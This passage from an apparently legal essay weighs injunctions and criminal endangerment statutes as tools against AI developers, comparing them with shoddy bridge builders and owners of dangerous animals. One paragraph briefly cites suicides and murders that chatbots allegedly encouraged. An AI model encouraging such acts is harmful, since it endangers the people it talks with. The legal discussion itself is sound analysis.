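In September, Florida's attorney general had similarly asked a state court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). That motion was still pending in mid-November, but OpenAI said that after the filing it had paused training its most capable models until it could add safeguards. A request for an injunction may therefore change a company's conduct before any judge rules, though OpenAI had other reasons for caution after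 the July incident. Slowing down also has legal risks, since another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to do so.

### Prosecuting the danger itself

Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it a crime to recklessly do something that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury. The usual example is pointing a gun at someone, where the Code presumes recklessness and danger even if the person holding the gun believed it was unloaded.

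The words "may place" could matter if a laboratory's run ended safely because the laws of physics ruled out the accident. The director might then argue that nobody had ever been in danger. That argument would be stronger in New York, where the statute requires conduct that "creates a substantial risk" of serious injury. Under either statute, the prosecutor would still have to prove recklessness, including that the risk was substantial.

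A prosecutor would also normally have to wait until the run had started. By the time of any trial, the world would have survived, and jurors might find it hard to believe the danger had been serious. Under the Code, the offense is a misdemeanor, with at most a year in jail. A conviction might deter the other nineteen directors, but it would come too late to prevent the first run.

One critic of AI developers argued in 2026 that endangerment law may already cover them. Someone who builds a bridge with substandard materials endangers the public before it falls, and the critic thought AI companies were doing similarly shoddy work. The companies could also resemble the owner of a dangerous animal who fails to restrain it. A prosecutor might strengthen the case by citing suicides and murders that chatbots allegedly encouraged.

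The critic, who was not a lawyer, had doubts about this. American law tends to punish conduct that resembles something that has already killed people, and it is unclear how close the resemblance must be. If a car chase endangers the public, a boat chase presumably does too, but building an AI system resembles familiar cases much less. Others who seemed to know more about the law were pessimistic. The critic still thought such a case could be won if the facts about AI and its risks were widely known and acknowledged.

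The bridge is the best of these comparisons because it involves an ordinary business and no malice. But a prosecutor can measure a builder's work against engineers' agreed standard for how strong a bridge should be, and AI developers have no such standard for preventing extinction. A prosecutor would have a better chance against a company that knowingly broke its own published safety rules, because a jury could compare what the company did with what it had said was necessary.
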